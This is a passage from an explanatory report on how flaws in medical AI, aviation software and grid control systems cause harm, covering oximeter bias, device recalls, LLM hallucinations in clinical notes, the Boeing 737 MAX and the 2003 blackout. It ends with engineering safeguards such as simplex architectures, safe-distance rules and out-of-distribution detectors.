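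The oximeter's error carries over into sleep apnea scores. Doctors often judge the severity of sleep apnea partly by counting the pauses in breathing that cause a large enough drop in the oximeter reading. Researchers at Mass General Brigham found that this method identified about 20% fewer of the breathing events detected by airflow in Black participants than in white participants, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026). A model trained on these scores would learn to underestimate the disease in Black patients, and testing it against the same scores would not reveal the mistake.

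Epic's model uses vital signs too. Wong and colleagues found no sign that the second version performed worse for any racial group after accounting for the groups' different rates of sepsis. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because they counted only sepsis patients who had received cultures and antibiotics, which left out anyone whose infection the doctors never noticed.

In 2013, the FDA recommended, but did not require, that manufacturers test oximeters on people with a range of skin tones. Sleep Review reports that only 25% of FDA clearance summaries since 2016 mention race, ethnicity or skin color, up from 4.1% before the recommendation. A manufacturer may have tested for skin tone without mentioning it in the summary, but hospitals then cannot tell which oximeters to buy.

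In 2021 the FDA warned the public about the error. In January 2025 it published draft guidance with stricter recommendations, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). According to Healthcare Dive, manufacturers would test each device on at least 150 people in three groups by skin tone. The guidance would not be binding even when final. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the guidance was still on the agency's second-tier list, which covers documents it will publish if resources permit. Guidance on AI-enabled devices was on the top list.

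Better sensors seem possible. In July, Philips (2026) announced a newly cleared sensor whose accuracy, the company says, differs by less than half a percentage point between light and dark skin. But a new sensor does not fix the oximeters already in use or correct the years of inaccurate readings in the records that developers use to train models.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked the FDA's recall database in November 2024 for all 950 AI-enabled medical devices the agency had cleared. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. This total counts a recall twice if it covered two devices.

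Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of the device's clearance, about double the rate for all devices cleared the same way. These early recalls affected only about 3.4% of the AI devices.

On the study's end date, 108 recalls (59%) were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years. Some of the recalled devices may still have been in use with known flaws, but an open recall does not prove this, because the FDA may close its file long after the repair.

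Devices without a reported clinical test had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, and those from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. The researchers suggest that investors may push public companies to launch products too quickly. These companies may also sell more devices, so more users come across their flaws. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2026 study, similarly found that missing information about clinical tests was among the strongest predictors of a recall. A good clinical test could plausibly have revealed some of the flaws, but neither result proves that testing would have prevented the recalls.

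Many recalls may have nothing to do with the AI. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the 182 to diagnostic or measurement errors, which a faulty model could cause, but others to delays, loss of function, or physical and biochemical hazards. Lee and colleagues had to rely on public summaries of how companies tested their devices, and they had little follow-up for devices cleared after 2022. They excluded software updates that companies did not label as recalls, so their count would miss flaws fixed that way. Another study, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled, a median of 1.2 years after authorization.

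### The TruDi surgical navigation system

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to it in 2021. The device had been on the market for about three years by then, and the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Reuters found in February 2026 that the FDA had since received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. According to these reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the reports allege that the system showed surgeons the wrong location for their instruments.

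Two patients who had strokes after operations in 2022 and 2023 have sued in Texas. They allege that TruDi's AI contributed to their injuries, and one of them argues that the product was safer before Acclarent added AI. The patient who had the 2023 operation alleges that Acclarent's president wanted AI in the product "as a marketing tool", that the surgeon had warned him, and that the company knew or should have known that the system was unreliable. If a court confirmed this, TruDi would be a clear case of a company keeping a product in use despite a known flaw. The claims are so far unproven, and Reuters could not verify them.

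Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed the system but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the system, its AI and any injury. Both suits were ongoing when Reuters published its findings.

Reports rose from about three a year to about 25, but the increase alone doesn't show that TruDi became more dangerous. A report to the FDA records that somebody connected a device with a problem, and doesn't establish that the device caused it. Reports can be incomplete, and people may file more of them after hearing of earlier injuries. If the number of operations with TruDi also grew ninefold, the number of reports per operation stayed about the same.

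Even a higher rate per operation would not prove that the AI was responsible, since Acclarent may have changed other parts of the system or surgeons may have started using it for harder cases. Investigators could learn more by replaying the recorded data from each operation through the old and new software and comparing where each version showed the instrument.

### Invented statements in medical notes

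Language models can produce *hallucinations*, fluent statements with no basis in the material they received. This matters in medicine because many doctors now use AI to draft their notes. The software transcribes the conversation with the patient, and a language model turns the transcript into a note for the doctor to check and sign.

For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (2025), by Elham Asgari and colleagues, clinicians compared 12,999 sentences in LLM-generated notes with the transcripts and found that 1.47% contained invented content. They classed 44% of these inventions as major, meaning that they could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The notes also left out relevant information from 3.45% of the transcript sentences.

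At an error rate of 1.47%, notes of 30 sentences would contain an average of 0.44 inventions each, with about one major invention in every five notes. The figure combines results from many versions of the model's instructions, and the better versions produced fewer errors. The researchers, some of whom worked for a company that sells such software, concluded that careful design could bring major errors below the rates reported for notes written by people. That may be right, but doctors who write their own notes were present for what they describe.

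Mahmud Omar and colleagues (2025) tested whether instructions could prevent a related error. They gave six language models 300 short patient cases, each with one invented detail, such as a laboratory test that doesn't exist. Depending on the model and setup, the models repeated or elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases. A warning in the instructions lowered the average from 66% to 44%, and the best model's rate from 53% to 23%. The newer models that have since replaced these may do better. The cases were also designed to mislead, so these rates do not show how often the error occurs with real patients.

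### Harm without an accident

A false line in a medical note, a late sepsis alert or a falsely high oxygen reading rarely causes what anyone would call an accident. Such errors make it somewhat more likely that a doctor will send a patient home too soon or start treatment too late. If the patient then dies, the illness is enough to explain the death, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the information had been correct and on time.

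In the four health systems that tested Epic's second version, roughly 7% to 13% of sepsis patients died in the hospital. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 sepsis patients a year, 10% of whom would die in any case, and a flawed model raises this to 11%. Ten more people die each year. But even with a perfect model, the number of deaths would vary by about ten from year to year by chance alone, since

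standard deviation = √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 9.5.

The hospital's managers therefore could not tell the flaw's effect from an unlucky year. Across 100 such hospitals, the flaw would cause 1,000 additional deaths a year, about ten times the chance variation of 95. Researchers could detect that increase, but only if they pooled the hospitals' records and compared the patients with similar ones treated without the model.

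The oximeter error shows how long such evidence can take. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, found that dangerously low oxygen despite a normal reading is probably more common in Black patients. Patients with this condition fairly consistently had worse outcomes. But decades after researchers first reported the error, the review still had too few studies, with methods too varied, to draw firm conclusions about how much the disparity harms Black patients.

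## What do aircraft, power grids and industrial plants show?

Unlike a late sepsis alert, an airliner crash can't go unnoticed. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, Boeing and the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), suspected a piece of software within days. They let the other aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and a second 737 MAX crashed less than five months later. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

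The software was conventional, a fixed rule that engineers had written, so the case is only a precedent for AI. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is a detailed account. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it from about 600,000 pages of records but could not interview some of the central people.

### A system that relied on one sensor

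An aircraft's *angle of attack* is the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too steep, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled close to a stall. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved part of the tail to push the nose down when the angle became too steep.

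The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS relied on only one. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down when nothing was wrong, and could do so repeatedly.

Boeing relied on the pilots to notice and stop this. In a simulator in late 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's internal documents put the typical reaction time at about four seconds and repeated the warning about slow reactions at least six times between 2015 and 2018. The company has found no record of telling the FAA.

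In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and gave it more power over the tail. A few hours after approving the change, the company asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Boeing's engineers and test pilots judged that repeated activations would be no worse than a single one. Indonesian investigators later found in a simulator that the control column became too heavy to move after two activations that the pilot did not counter.

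Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved MCAS, told the committee's staff that he had not known about the single sensor, the repeated activations or the test pilot's slow response. So part of the problem was that the decision-maker did not know about a flaw that others knew about.

### The alert that did not work

The MAX was supposed to warn pilots of a faulty sensor by displaying an "AOA Disagree" alert when its two angle-of-attack readings differed by more than ten degrees for more than ten seconds. The alert was a standard feature, but it did not work on more than 80% of the aircraft.

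An earlier repair had disabled the alert. In 2015 Boeing asked its software supplier to fix a different fault in the display, and the supplier's solution made the alert work only on aircraft with an optional dial that few airlines bought. Boeing tested the new software, saw that the original fault was gone, and accepted the software. Retraining a model can cause the same kind of regression, although in Boeing's case engineers could trace it to a specific change.

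In August 2017, three months after the MAX entered service, Boeing discovered that the alert was missing. An internal review concluded that this did not affect safety and that the repair could wait for a software update planned for 2020. A Boeing employee authorized to check compliance on the FAA's behalf agreed. Another employee wanted to send pilots a bulletin about the alert they might be missing. Boeing drafted a less urgent notice to airlines but never sent it, and a year later it gave Lion Air a manual that still described the alert as working.

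By November 2018, about 200 aircraft were flying without the alert. Boeing maintains that the alert provided only supplementary information, and the FAA agreed that safety rules did not require it. But the FAA also said that once the alert was part of the approved design, it had to work on every aircraft.

Deferring the fix would be easier to defend if Boeing had told the airlines that the alert was missing. Mechanics could then have checked the sensors another way. Without that warning, a pilot who trusted the manual might have taken the absence of an alert as a sign that both sensors were working. The review also seems to have considered the alert separately from MCAS, which made a faulty sensor much more dangerous.

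### Lion Air and the pilot directive

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A wrongly calibrated sensor had triggered MCAS more than 20 times in about six minutes. The aircraft had the same trouble on its previous flight, but that crew switched off the electric motor that moved the tail and landed safely. A working alert on that flight could have led mechanics to the sensor before the next crew took off.

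On November 7 the FAA issued an emergency directive, a legally binding order, based on a bulletin Boeing had sent the day before. The directive warned pilots that a faulty sensor could push the nose down and reminded them of the existing procedure for cutting power to the tail motor, but it did not mention MCAS. Pilots learned of MCAS a few days later from a Boeing message to airlines and from the press.

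A Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union at a meeting on November 27 that "the function and the trained pilot" were both part of the system. Boeing's representatives acknowledged that another fatal accident would be even worse than the first, and they expected to finish the software changes in perhaps six weeks.

### The FAA's estimate of 15 more crashes

On December 3, FAA staff estimated how many crashes would follow if Boeing never repaired MCAS. They assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly and that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft. Even with the directive in force, they predicted more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, killing over 2,900 people, some of them on the ground.

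The committee's staff put that lifetime at 30 years, which means a crash about every two years. Good Morning America reported it as about 45 years, or a crash every three. Using the shorter figure, and treating the fleet as if it were always at full size,

15 crashes ÷ (4,800 aircraft × 30 years) ≈ 1 crash per 9,600 aircraft-years.

The FAA expected a repair by July 2019, eight months away. If about 400 aircraft flew until then, they would accumulate some 270 aircraft-years, and the chance of a crash would be about 3%. This rough calculation is not the FAA's, but it shows how officials could find the lifetime figure unacceptable and still regard the next few months as fairly safe.

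The result depends heavily on the assumption about pilots. If one pilot in ten failed to respond correctly, the chance of a crash within eight months would be about 24%. There were already reasons to doubt the FAA's assumption that 99 pilots in 100 would respond correctly. Boeing's test pilot had reacted too slowly, although the FAA apparently did not know this. One of the two Lion Air crews that had faced the failure had crashed, although two cases are too few to calculate a rate and neither crew had received the directive.

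Kroll and colleagues warn that organizations often multiply several assumed small probabilities and then ignore the risk because the product is tiny. Similarly, Boeing considered the loss of one sensor followed by a false reading from the other extremely improbable, so it decided not to test that combination. The FAA's estimate, by contrast, was alarming even with a generous assumption about pilots.

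### Why the MAX kept flying

According to FAA Administrator Steve Dickson, the agency had decided that redesigning MCAS was the permanent solution by the time it issued the November directive, before its staff made the estimate. FAA staff presented the estimate to a review board in Seattle on December 11, and flights continued. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, later said he was not familiar with the estimate's details. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish which other senior officials had seen it.

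Bahrami defended the decision to wait for the redesign by saying that pilots are part of the system and that the FAA relies on them to do certain things. In February 2019, he and his colleagues told two members of Congress that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off".

Boeing and the FAA also reviewed how MCAS had been approved. Boeing acknowledged in December that it had not repeated its failure analysis after the 2016 redesign, but found that this broke no rule. A draft FAA review in February also found that Boeing had complied with the rules. The reviews covered whether Boeing had followed the process, which was of little help in deciding whether the aircraft should fly.

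On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people. MCAS had activated four times after a false sensor reading. The crew cut the power to the tail motor, as the directive instructed, but could not turn the tail's control wheel by hand at that speed and apparently switched the power back on. Two days later the FAA still saw no basis for grounding the MAX, though China, Britain, France, Germany and other countries had already done so. The FAA grounded the aircraft on March 13.

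### What the case teaches about interim measures

Some interim measures reduce how often a flaw has a chance to cause harm, as Waymo did by keeping its cars away from roads likely to flood. Others help people respond when the flaw appears. The FAA's directive was of this second kind. It left MCAS dependent on one sensor and relied on pilots to intervene, although that defense had just failed.

Warning the pilots was still worthwhile, because the crew on the earlier Lion Air flight had shown that the procedure could work. But the FAA needed evidence that ordinary crews could carry it out in time, without practice and with several alarms sounding. Simulator sessions with airline pilots could have provided some of that evidence within weeks.

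Exposure to the flaw grew between the two crashes as Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft, bringing the fleet to 387. The FAA could have stopped new deliveries until the repair was ready, which would have cost Boeing money but would not have disrupted airlines' schedules. That alone would not have protected passengers on the aircraft already delivered.

An estimated repair date also makes an interim measure look safer than it is if the repair takes longer. The six weeks mentioned in November 2018 had passed long before the Ethiopian crash. The MAX was still grounded in September 2020, after more than 375,000 hours of engineering and testing on the redesign, according to Boeing's statement in Insurance Journal's *House Report Slams FAA, Boeing for 'Horrific Culmination' of Failures* (2020). Much of that work came after the grounding, when regulators were demanding more, so it does not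 show how long a minimal repair would have taken. Still, an agency that accepts a risk for a few months should reconsider when those months are over.

### Why industrial controllers go unpatched

Airlines can ground an aircraft and use another, but a power station or waterworks often has no spare. Such plants run on *operational technology*, the computers that read sensors and operate valves, switches and motors. Many of these computers stay in service for decades, and some run for years with security vulnerabilities that their makers have published and know how to fix.

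To install a patch, the operator may have to restart the controller and so stop whatever it controls. Plants that run around the clock save such work for planned maintenance. Suppose a plant stops every 18 months and its equipment makers publish ten relevant patches a year. Each patch then waits nine months on average, so even an operator that installs every patch at the first opportunity averages seven or eight outstanding patches. A patch that misses a maintenance stop because engineers are still testing it waits another 18 months.

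The tests are necessary because a patch can stop a plant. In March 2008 an engineer updated a computer on the business network of the Hatch nuclear power plant in Georgia. When the computer restarted, it reset data in the control system. The safety systems treated the missing data as a loss of cooling water and shut down the reactor, which stayed offline for about two days. The mistaken shutdown was safe, but such cases give operators good reason to be cautious about patches. Some old controllers will never get a patch because their makers have stopped supporting them.

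Leaving a vulnerability open may be reasonable if attackers cannot reach the controller. Operators therefore separate control networks from the internet and office computers. The danger increases when somebody adds a connection, for example to send data to a new AI service. Outsiders cannot easily tell how many controllers remain unpatched, because publishing a list would help attackers.

### Where AI is used in grids and plants

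In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from six other countries published guidance for operators of essential services. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) lists established and potential uses of AI at different levels of a plant:

| Level | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|
| Individual controllers | Small trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a known safe state |
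| Supervision of one process | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| Supervision of a whole site | Predictions of when equipment will need maintenance, and recommendations to operators |
| Business networks | Language models and AI agents that improve workflows, and tools that detect threats |

The list does not show how common each use is. CISA mentions that suppliers in the electricity sector are building models into their devices to predict changes in the grid's frequency, which falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand. A grid operator who sees a predicted fall can bring in extra power early, but a wrong prediction could lead the operator to do so needlessly or too late.

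In most of these uses, the AI only advises people, which limits the direct damage a wrong answer can do. But advice can still be dangerous if operators depend on it. In its worked example, CISA describes a fictional model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, and the only risk CISA lists is that staff might replace equipment too early. Missing a real failure seems worse, because staff who trust the model may skip an inspection that would have revealed the failing part.

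Distribution shift is a particular problem in plants because operators keep changing them. A model that has learned what a pump's normal vibration looks like may raise false alarms after the plant switches to a thicker liquid, or mistake a real fault for an effect of the change. Engineers can retrain the model on new data, but at first they have few examples of how the altered process fails.

### What the official guidance recommends

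CISA advises operators to ask first whether an established technology would do the job. It says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, partly because they can invent information. They are also open to prompt injection. CISA advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without human involvement, and to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control when the AI's output falls below a set standard. Staff need to keep practicing manual operation so that they can take over.

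To keep attackers out of the control network, CISA recommends sending data from the network to the AI system without giving that system permanent access back in. This works well for a model that predicts maintenance needs, but not for one that must adjust a valve every second.

The guidance also recommends contract terms that let the operator switch AI features off. It asks suppliers to tell customers when they find signs that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Boeing's unsent notice about the broken alert shows why requiring suppliers to disclose flaws would be useful. A supplier that can choose whether to report a flaw may decide that it is not serious enough, without knowing how the customer relies on the product.

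All of this is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act sets legal duties for AI that serves as a safety component in electricity, gas, heating, water or road traffic. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) explains these rules. It also points out that some tasks, such as balancing loads on a grid within milliseconds, are too fast for anyone to approve each action, so safety there has to come from built-in limits and fallbacks.

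CISA's guidance and Sharma and Pursiainen's argument for caution are based on how the technology works and on experience with other complex systems, rather than on a documented accident caused by AI in a grid or plant. That is a reasonable basis for precautions, but it cannot show how often AI fails in these settings or how serious the failures are. Operators may also have had failures they did not make public.

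### How a local fault becomes a blackout

Electricity grids are a clear example of how a small failure can spread. When a power line fails, its current immediately shifts to other lines. Suppose three identical lines each carry 60 megawatts and can carry up to 100. If one fails, the other two carry 90 each. If a second fails, the last one would have to carry 180, so automatic protection disconnects it to prevent damage. The load then moves to more distant lines and may overload them too. Perrow would call such a system tightly coupled.

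At 2:14 p.m. on August 14, 2003, the alarm program in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working without the operators noticing. The program was conventional software. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut off, although none was carrying more than its rated load. Without alarms, the operators did not realize how weak their grid had become, even when people from neighboring companies called about problems. If they had understood this, they could have cut power to some customers around Cleveland and Akron to relieve the remaining lines.

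Shortly after 4 p.m. another major line disconnected, and within minutes the failure spread across the northeastern United States and Ontario, leaving about 50 million people without power. The regional grid coordinator could not give FirstEnergy an early warning because its own monitoring software was not working for most of the afternoon. An analyst had turned off the program's automatic runs while fixing a problem and forgotten to turn them back on.

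Some of the causes were known before the blackout. Utilities had long known that trees could short-circuit power lines, and contact with trees had contributed to large blackouts in the western US in 1996. On the day of the blackout, FirstEnergy's computer staff learned that servers had failed and restarted one, but they did not tell the operators or check with them that the alarms were working. Engineers discovered the bug in the alarm program only after the blackout, when weeks of searching revealed that two parts of the program could try to change the same data at the same moment.

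AI could make such cascades more or less likely. A model that detects an overload early gives operators more time to respond. But CISA warns that automated decisions can make a plant's actions more dependent on one another. Sharma and Pursiainen also argue that models trained on normal variation perform poorly in the unfamiliar conditions of a crisis.

Devices on a grid that run the same software can also fail together, like the cars in a robotaxi fleet. For example, 200,000 home batteries supplying five kilowatts each would together supply 1,000 megawatts, as much as a large power station. If they all ran the same control software, and it misread an unusual disturbance and disconnected them, the grid would lose all of that power at once. Grid operators keep reserves for the sudden loss of a large power station, but they would plan for this loss only if they knew that the batteries could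 fail together.

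## What can engineers do about a flaw they cannot remove?

A grid operator cannot correct the software in 200,000 home batteries, but it could limit the damage from a shared fault by requiring that no more than a tenth of them run the same version. Engineers usually consider such measures in a fixed order. They first try to remove the hazard from the design, then to restrict the system's use, to add independent protection, or to make the system detect trouble and stop. They rely on warnings only as a last resort. The stronger measures depend on fewer things going right at the moment of danger, as Waymo's flood flaw illustrates:

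| Measure | What it could mean for the flood flaw | What has to go right during a flood |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Take low-lying roads off the map for good | Nothing, if the map is correct |
| Restrict use | Suspend service when flooding is likely | The forecast or alert comes in time |
| Add independent protection | Fit a water sensor that applies the brakes, whatever the driving software decides | The sensor and the brakes work |
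| Detect and stop | Have the car stop when a scene looks unfamiliar | The car notices and has a safe place to stop |
| Warn | Tell passengers about the flaw | A passenger sees the water and can stop the car |

### Removing the hazard

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, use fire as an example. Engineers can remove the flammable material and anything that might ignite it, or they can install an extinguishing system. But that system may fail, which is a new hazard.

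Engineers who cannot remove a flaw from a trained model can sometimes remove the situations in which it does harm. Driverless metro trains run on closed tracks, often with doors along the platform edge, so their control systems do not have to recognize cyclists or construction zones. Vancouver has run driverless trains since 1985.

Removing the hazard often removes much of the benefit too. A robotaxi that runs only on closed tracks can't take passengers door to door. The risk may also move elsewhere. If a hospital switches off a flawed sepsis model, it misses cases the model would have caught. If a city withdraws its robotaxis, some people who would have taken one will drive home tired or drunk.

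### Restricting use

Engineers can restrict a system by narrowing its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is allowed to operate. This works best when the limit is a place. While Waymo kept its cars off freeways in May and June 2026, none of them could drive into a freeway construction zone. Weather limits are harder to enforce, because a road can flood within minutes and the car or its operator has to notice that conditions have exceeded the limits.

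According to NHTSA, every affected Waymo car had the flood restriction by April 20, 2026. A month later, a sudden downpour flooded streets in Atlanta, and an empty Waymo car got stuck in the water. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports the company's explanation that the car got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any flood warning, watch or advisory, and before any of Waymo's own triggers took effect.

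Another car drove a journalist into a flooded road at normal speed that day and later took the more deeply flooded of two lanes under a bridge, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). The newspaper asked how a car would respond to flooding from a burst water main, which no weather service would predict, but Waymo did not answer.

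Waymo then paused service in six southern cities, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). In November it paused service in San Francisco after several cars that could not navigate flooded streets caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). The restriction may still have prevented other incidents, though nobody can count the floods that Waymo's cars avoided.

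Some systems can recognize their limits much more easily than a self-driving car can. Bloomfield and Rushby describe *viability domains*, regions of operation in which a system stays safe. The operators of a nuclear reactor can check that it is inside such a region with a few measurements of temperature, pressure, flow and nuclear activity, without knowing exactly what is happening in the core. A self-driving car has to infer whether a road is passable from its sensors and trained models, which may themselves contain the flaw. Waymo's remedy for construction zones takes this problem into account. According to NHTSA, it includes software to keep a car from entering a zone and software to detect that it is already inside one.

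A restriction also has to be hard to ignore. Sharma and Pursiainen note that the EU AI Act's oversight measures for high-risk systems include, where relevant, built-in limits that the system cannot override. Tesla's manual limited where drivers could use Autosteer, but the software let them use it outside those limits.

### A simple controller that can take over

In a *simplex architecture*, a simple controller that engineers can verify thoroughly takes over from a complex one when necessary. The complex controller can be a trained model. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the idea in the 1990s.

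Take an invented chemical reactor that must stay below 200°C. A model adjusts the heating to get as much product as possible. The simple controller can only shut off the heat and open a cooling valve. In tests, the temperature rose by at most 8 degrees after such a shutdown, and by at most 1 degree between two checks. The system then works like this:

1. The model proposes a heating level.
2. A separate switching program reads the temperature from its own sensor. It checks whether the simple controller could still keep the reactor below 200°C if it took over at the next check. With these figures, it could if the temperature is now below 191°C.
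3. If so, the program passes the model's command to the heater.
4. If not, the program blocks the command and gives control to the simple controller.
5. The program returns control to the model only after the temperature has fallen well below the limit, so that the two controllers do not keep taking over from each other.

The switching program has to hand control to the simple controller early enough for it to keep the reactor below the real limit. Engineers then need to verify only the switching program, the simple controller, and the equipment both rely on, because these parts keep the reactor from overheating whatever the model does.

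Boeing's 777 airliner is a conventional example of independent protection. Its flight computers normally run sophisticated control software written for the 777 but can fall back on simpler rules derived from the older 747. The Therac-20 radiation therapy machine is better evidence that such protection works, because its separate circuits kept the beam off.

The protection fails if the engineers' assumptions about the equipment are wrong. If dirty pipes slow the cooling and the temperature rises 15 degrees after a shutdown, switching at 191°C is too late. Engineers can set the switch to happen at 170°C to be safe, but then the simple controller will often interrupt production unnecessarily, and the plant's managers may want to turn the protection off.

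Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards of this kind where checking an answer is easier than producing it. In 2024 they found no mention of guards in the company and government frameworks for advanced AI that they examined. The only exception was a research proposal that covered part of the process. The frameworks relied on weak tests and on adjusting the model itself, which they compare to "the fox guarding the henhouse". International technical guidance for AI in safety functions is closer to their view. According to Sharma and Pursiainen, it covers using non-AI safety functions around equipment that AI controls.

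### A formula for keeping a safe distance

A guard for a car needs a precise rule for what counts as dangerous. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, proposed a set of such rules called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS). When one car follows another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

d = v₁t + ½at² + (v₁ + at)² ÷ 2b − v₂² ÷ 2B,

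or zero if the result is negative. Here v₁ is the speed of the following car and v₂ that of the car ahead. The response time is t, and a is the most the following car might accelerate during that time. The following car will brake at a rate of at least b, while the car ahead might brake as hard as B.

The first two terms give the distance the following car covers before it starts to brake, and the third gives its braking distance. The formula then subtracts the braking distance of the car ahead. Suppose both cars are traveling at 20 meters per second (45 mph), with t = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 meters per second squared. Then

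d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 meters.

A guard can calculate this distance for every maneuver a trained model proposes and reject those that would bring the car too close. If the assumptions hold, the car provably will not hit the one ahead, however hard that car brakes.

The guard can fail if its assumptions are wrong. If worn tires reduce b from 4 to 3, the safe distance grows to about 59 meters, and a car that stays 40 meters back could crash even though it follows its rule. The guard also cannot help if the sensors miss the other car.

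A well-built guard can still enforce the wrong rule. RSS would not have kept the Waymo car out of the creek in San Antonio, because its formula concerns the distance to other vehicles. Similarly, Bloomfield and Rushby point out that no modern airliner has crashed because its software failed to meet its specification. Investigators have instead traced software-related failures to wrong or incomplete requirements, as with Boeing's MCAS.

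### Two channels with a shared weakness

Engineers can also protect a system with *redundancy*, in which two or more channels do the same job so that one can fail without causing harm. Suppose a car has two channels for detecting obstacles, and each misses one obstacle in 1,000. If they fail independently, they will both miss one obstacle in a million.

But suppose that one in 20 of each channel's misses has a cause that disables both, such as a dip in the power supply. Among a million obstacles, we would then expect:

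| Kind of miss | Number |
|---|---|
| Missed by each channel, counted separately | 1,000 |
| Missed by both because of the shared cause | 50 |
| Missed by both through coincidence | About 1 |

The two channels therefore fail together about 51 times in a million rather than once in a million. If engineers make each channel's separate faults ten times rarer, the coincidental failures will almost disappear, but the 50 shared failures will remain. To reduce those, they have to find and remove the shared cause, for example by giving each channel its own power supply.

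Shared causes of failure are hard to avoid even when different people build the channels. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students independently write 27 versions of the same program, then ran them on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of those cases, far more than if their failures had been independent. Some difficult problems apparently led different programmers to make mistakes on the same inputs. Two models trained on the same pictures of roads will probably share weaknesses too.

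Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that using different designs makes a system more reliable overall. But they consider it very difficult to establish how much it helps, or to show that it helps in a particular case. A company should therefore use channels with different designs where it can afford them, but should not multiply their failure rates and present the result as evidence of safety.

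### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can also add a check for inputs the system is likely to get wrong. An *out-of-distribution detector* scores how similar an input is to the training data and flags the input if the score falls below a threshold.

One simple method uses the model's own confidence. A classifier calculates a number z for each possible answer and converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to one:

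pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) ÷ [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)].

One detector for unfamiliar images uses the model's highest probability as its score. If a scan-reading model gives probabilities of 97%, 2% and 1% to its three possible diagnoses, the score is 97%. If it gives 40%, 35% and 25%, the score is 40%, and a detector that flags scores below 60% flags the scan. But a model can be very confident about an image unlike anything in its training data, because the probabilities have to add up to 100% even when none of the diagnoses is right. Other detectors compare the model's internal representation of an image with those of its training images and use the distance to the nearest ones as the score.

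The threshold determines which mistakes the detector makes. Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 scans a month, 100 of them with a new scanner whose images the model often misreads. These invented figures show the trade-off:

| Threshold | New scanner's images flagged | Familiar images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 of 100 | 198 of 9,900 |
| Medium | 80 of 100 | 990 of 9,900 |
| High | 95 of 100 | 2,970 of 9,900 |

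With the high threshold, radiologists would have to recheck more than 3,000 scans a month to catch 95 of the 100 doubtful ones, and would still miss five. The developers of Tesla's visibility monitor faced the same kind of choice. A better detector reduces the trade-off, but only a perfect one would remove it.

Detectors do better on easy tests than on realistic ones. In the 2023 version of OpenOOD, a public benchmark, the simple confidence score had an AUC of about 0.85 on unfamiliar images that looked very different from the training photographs, and about 0.76 on images of new kinds of objects that resembled the familiar ones. Newer methods have raised the first figure above 0.95 but the second only to about 0.8. The harder test is probably closer to what a car or hospital needs, although photographs of everyday objects are an imperfect substitute for road scenes or medical scans.

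A detector for unfamiliar scenes can flag harmless ones and miss dangerous ones. A car can safely pass a bus even if the advertisement on it never appeared in the car's training data. Waymo's car in San Antonio detected the floodwater and drove in anyway, so such a detector might not have helped.

### When is it safe to stop?

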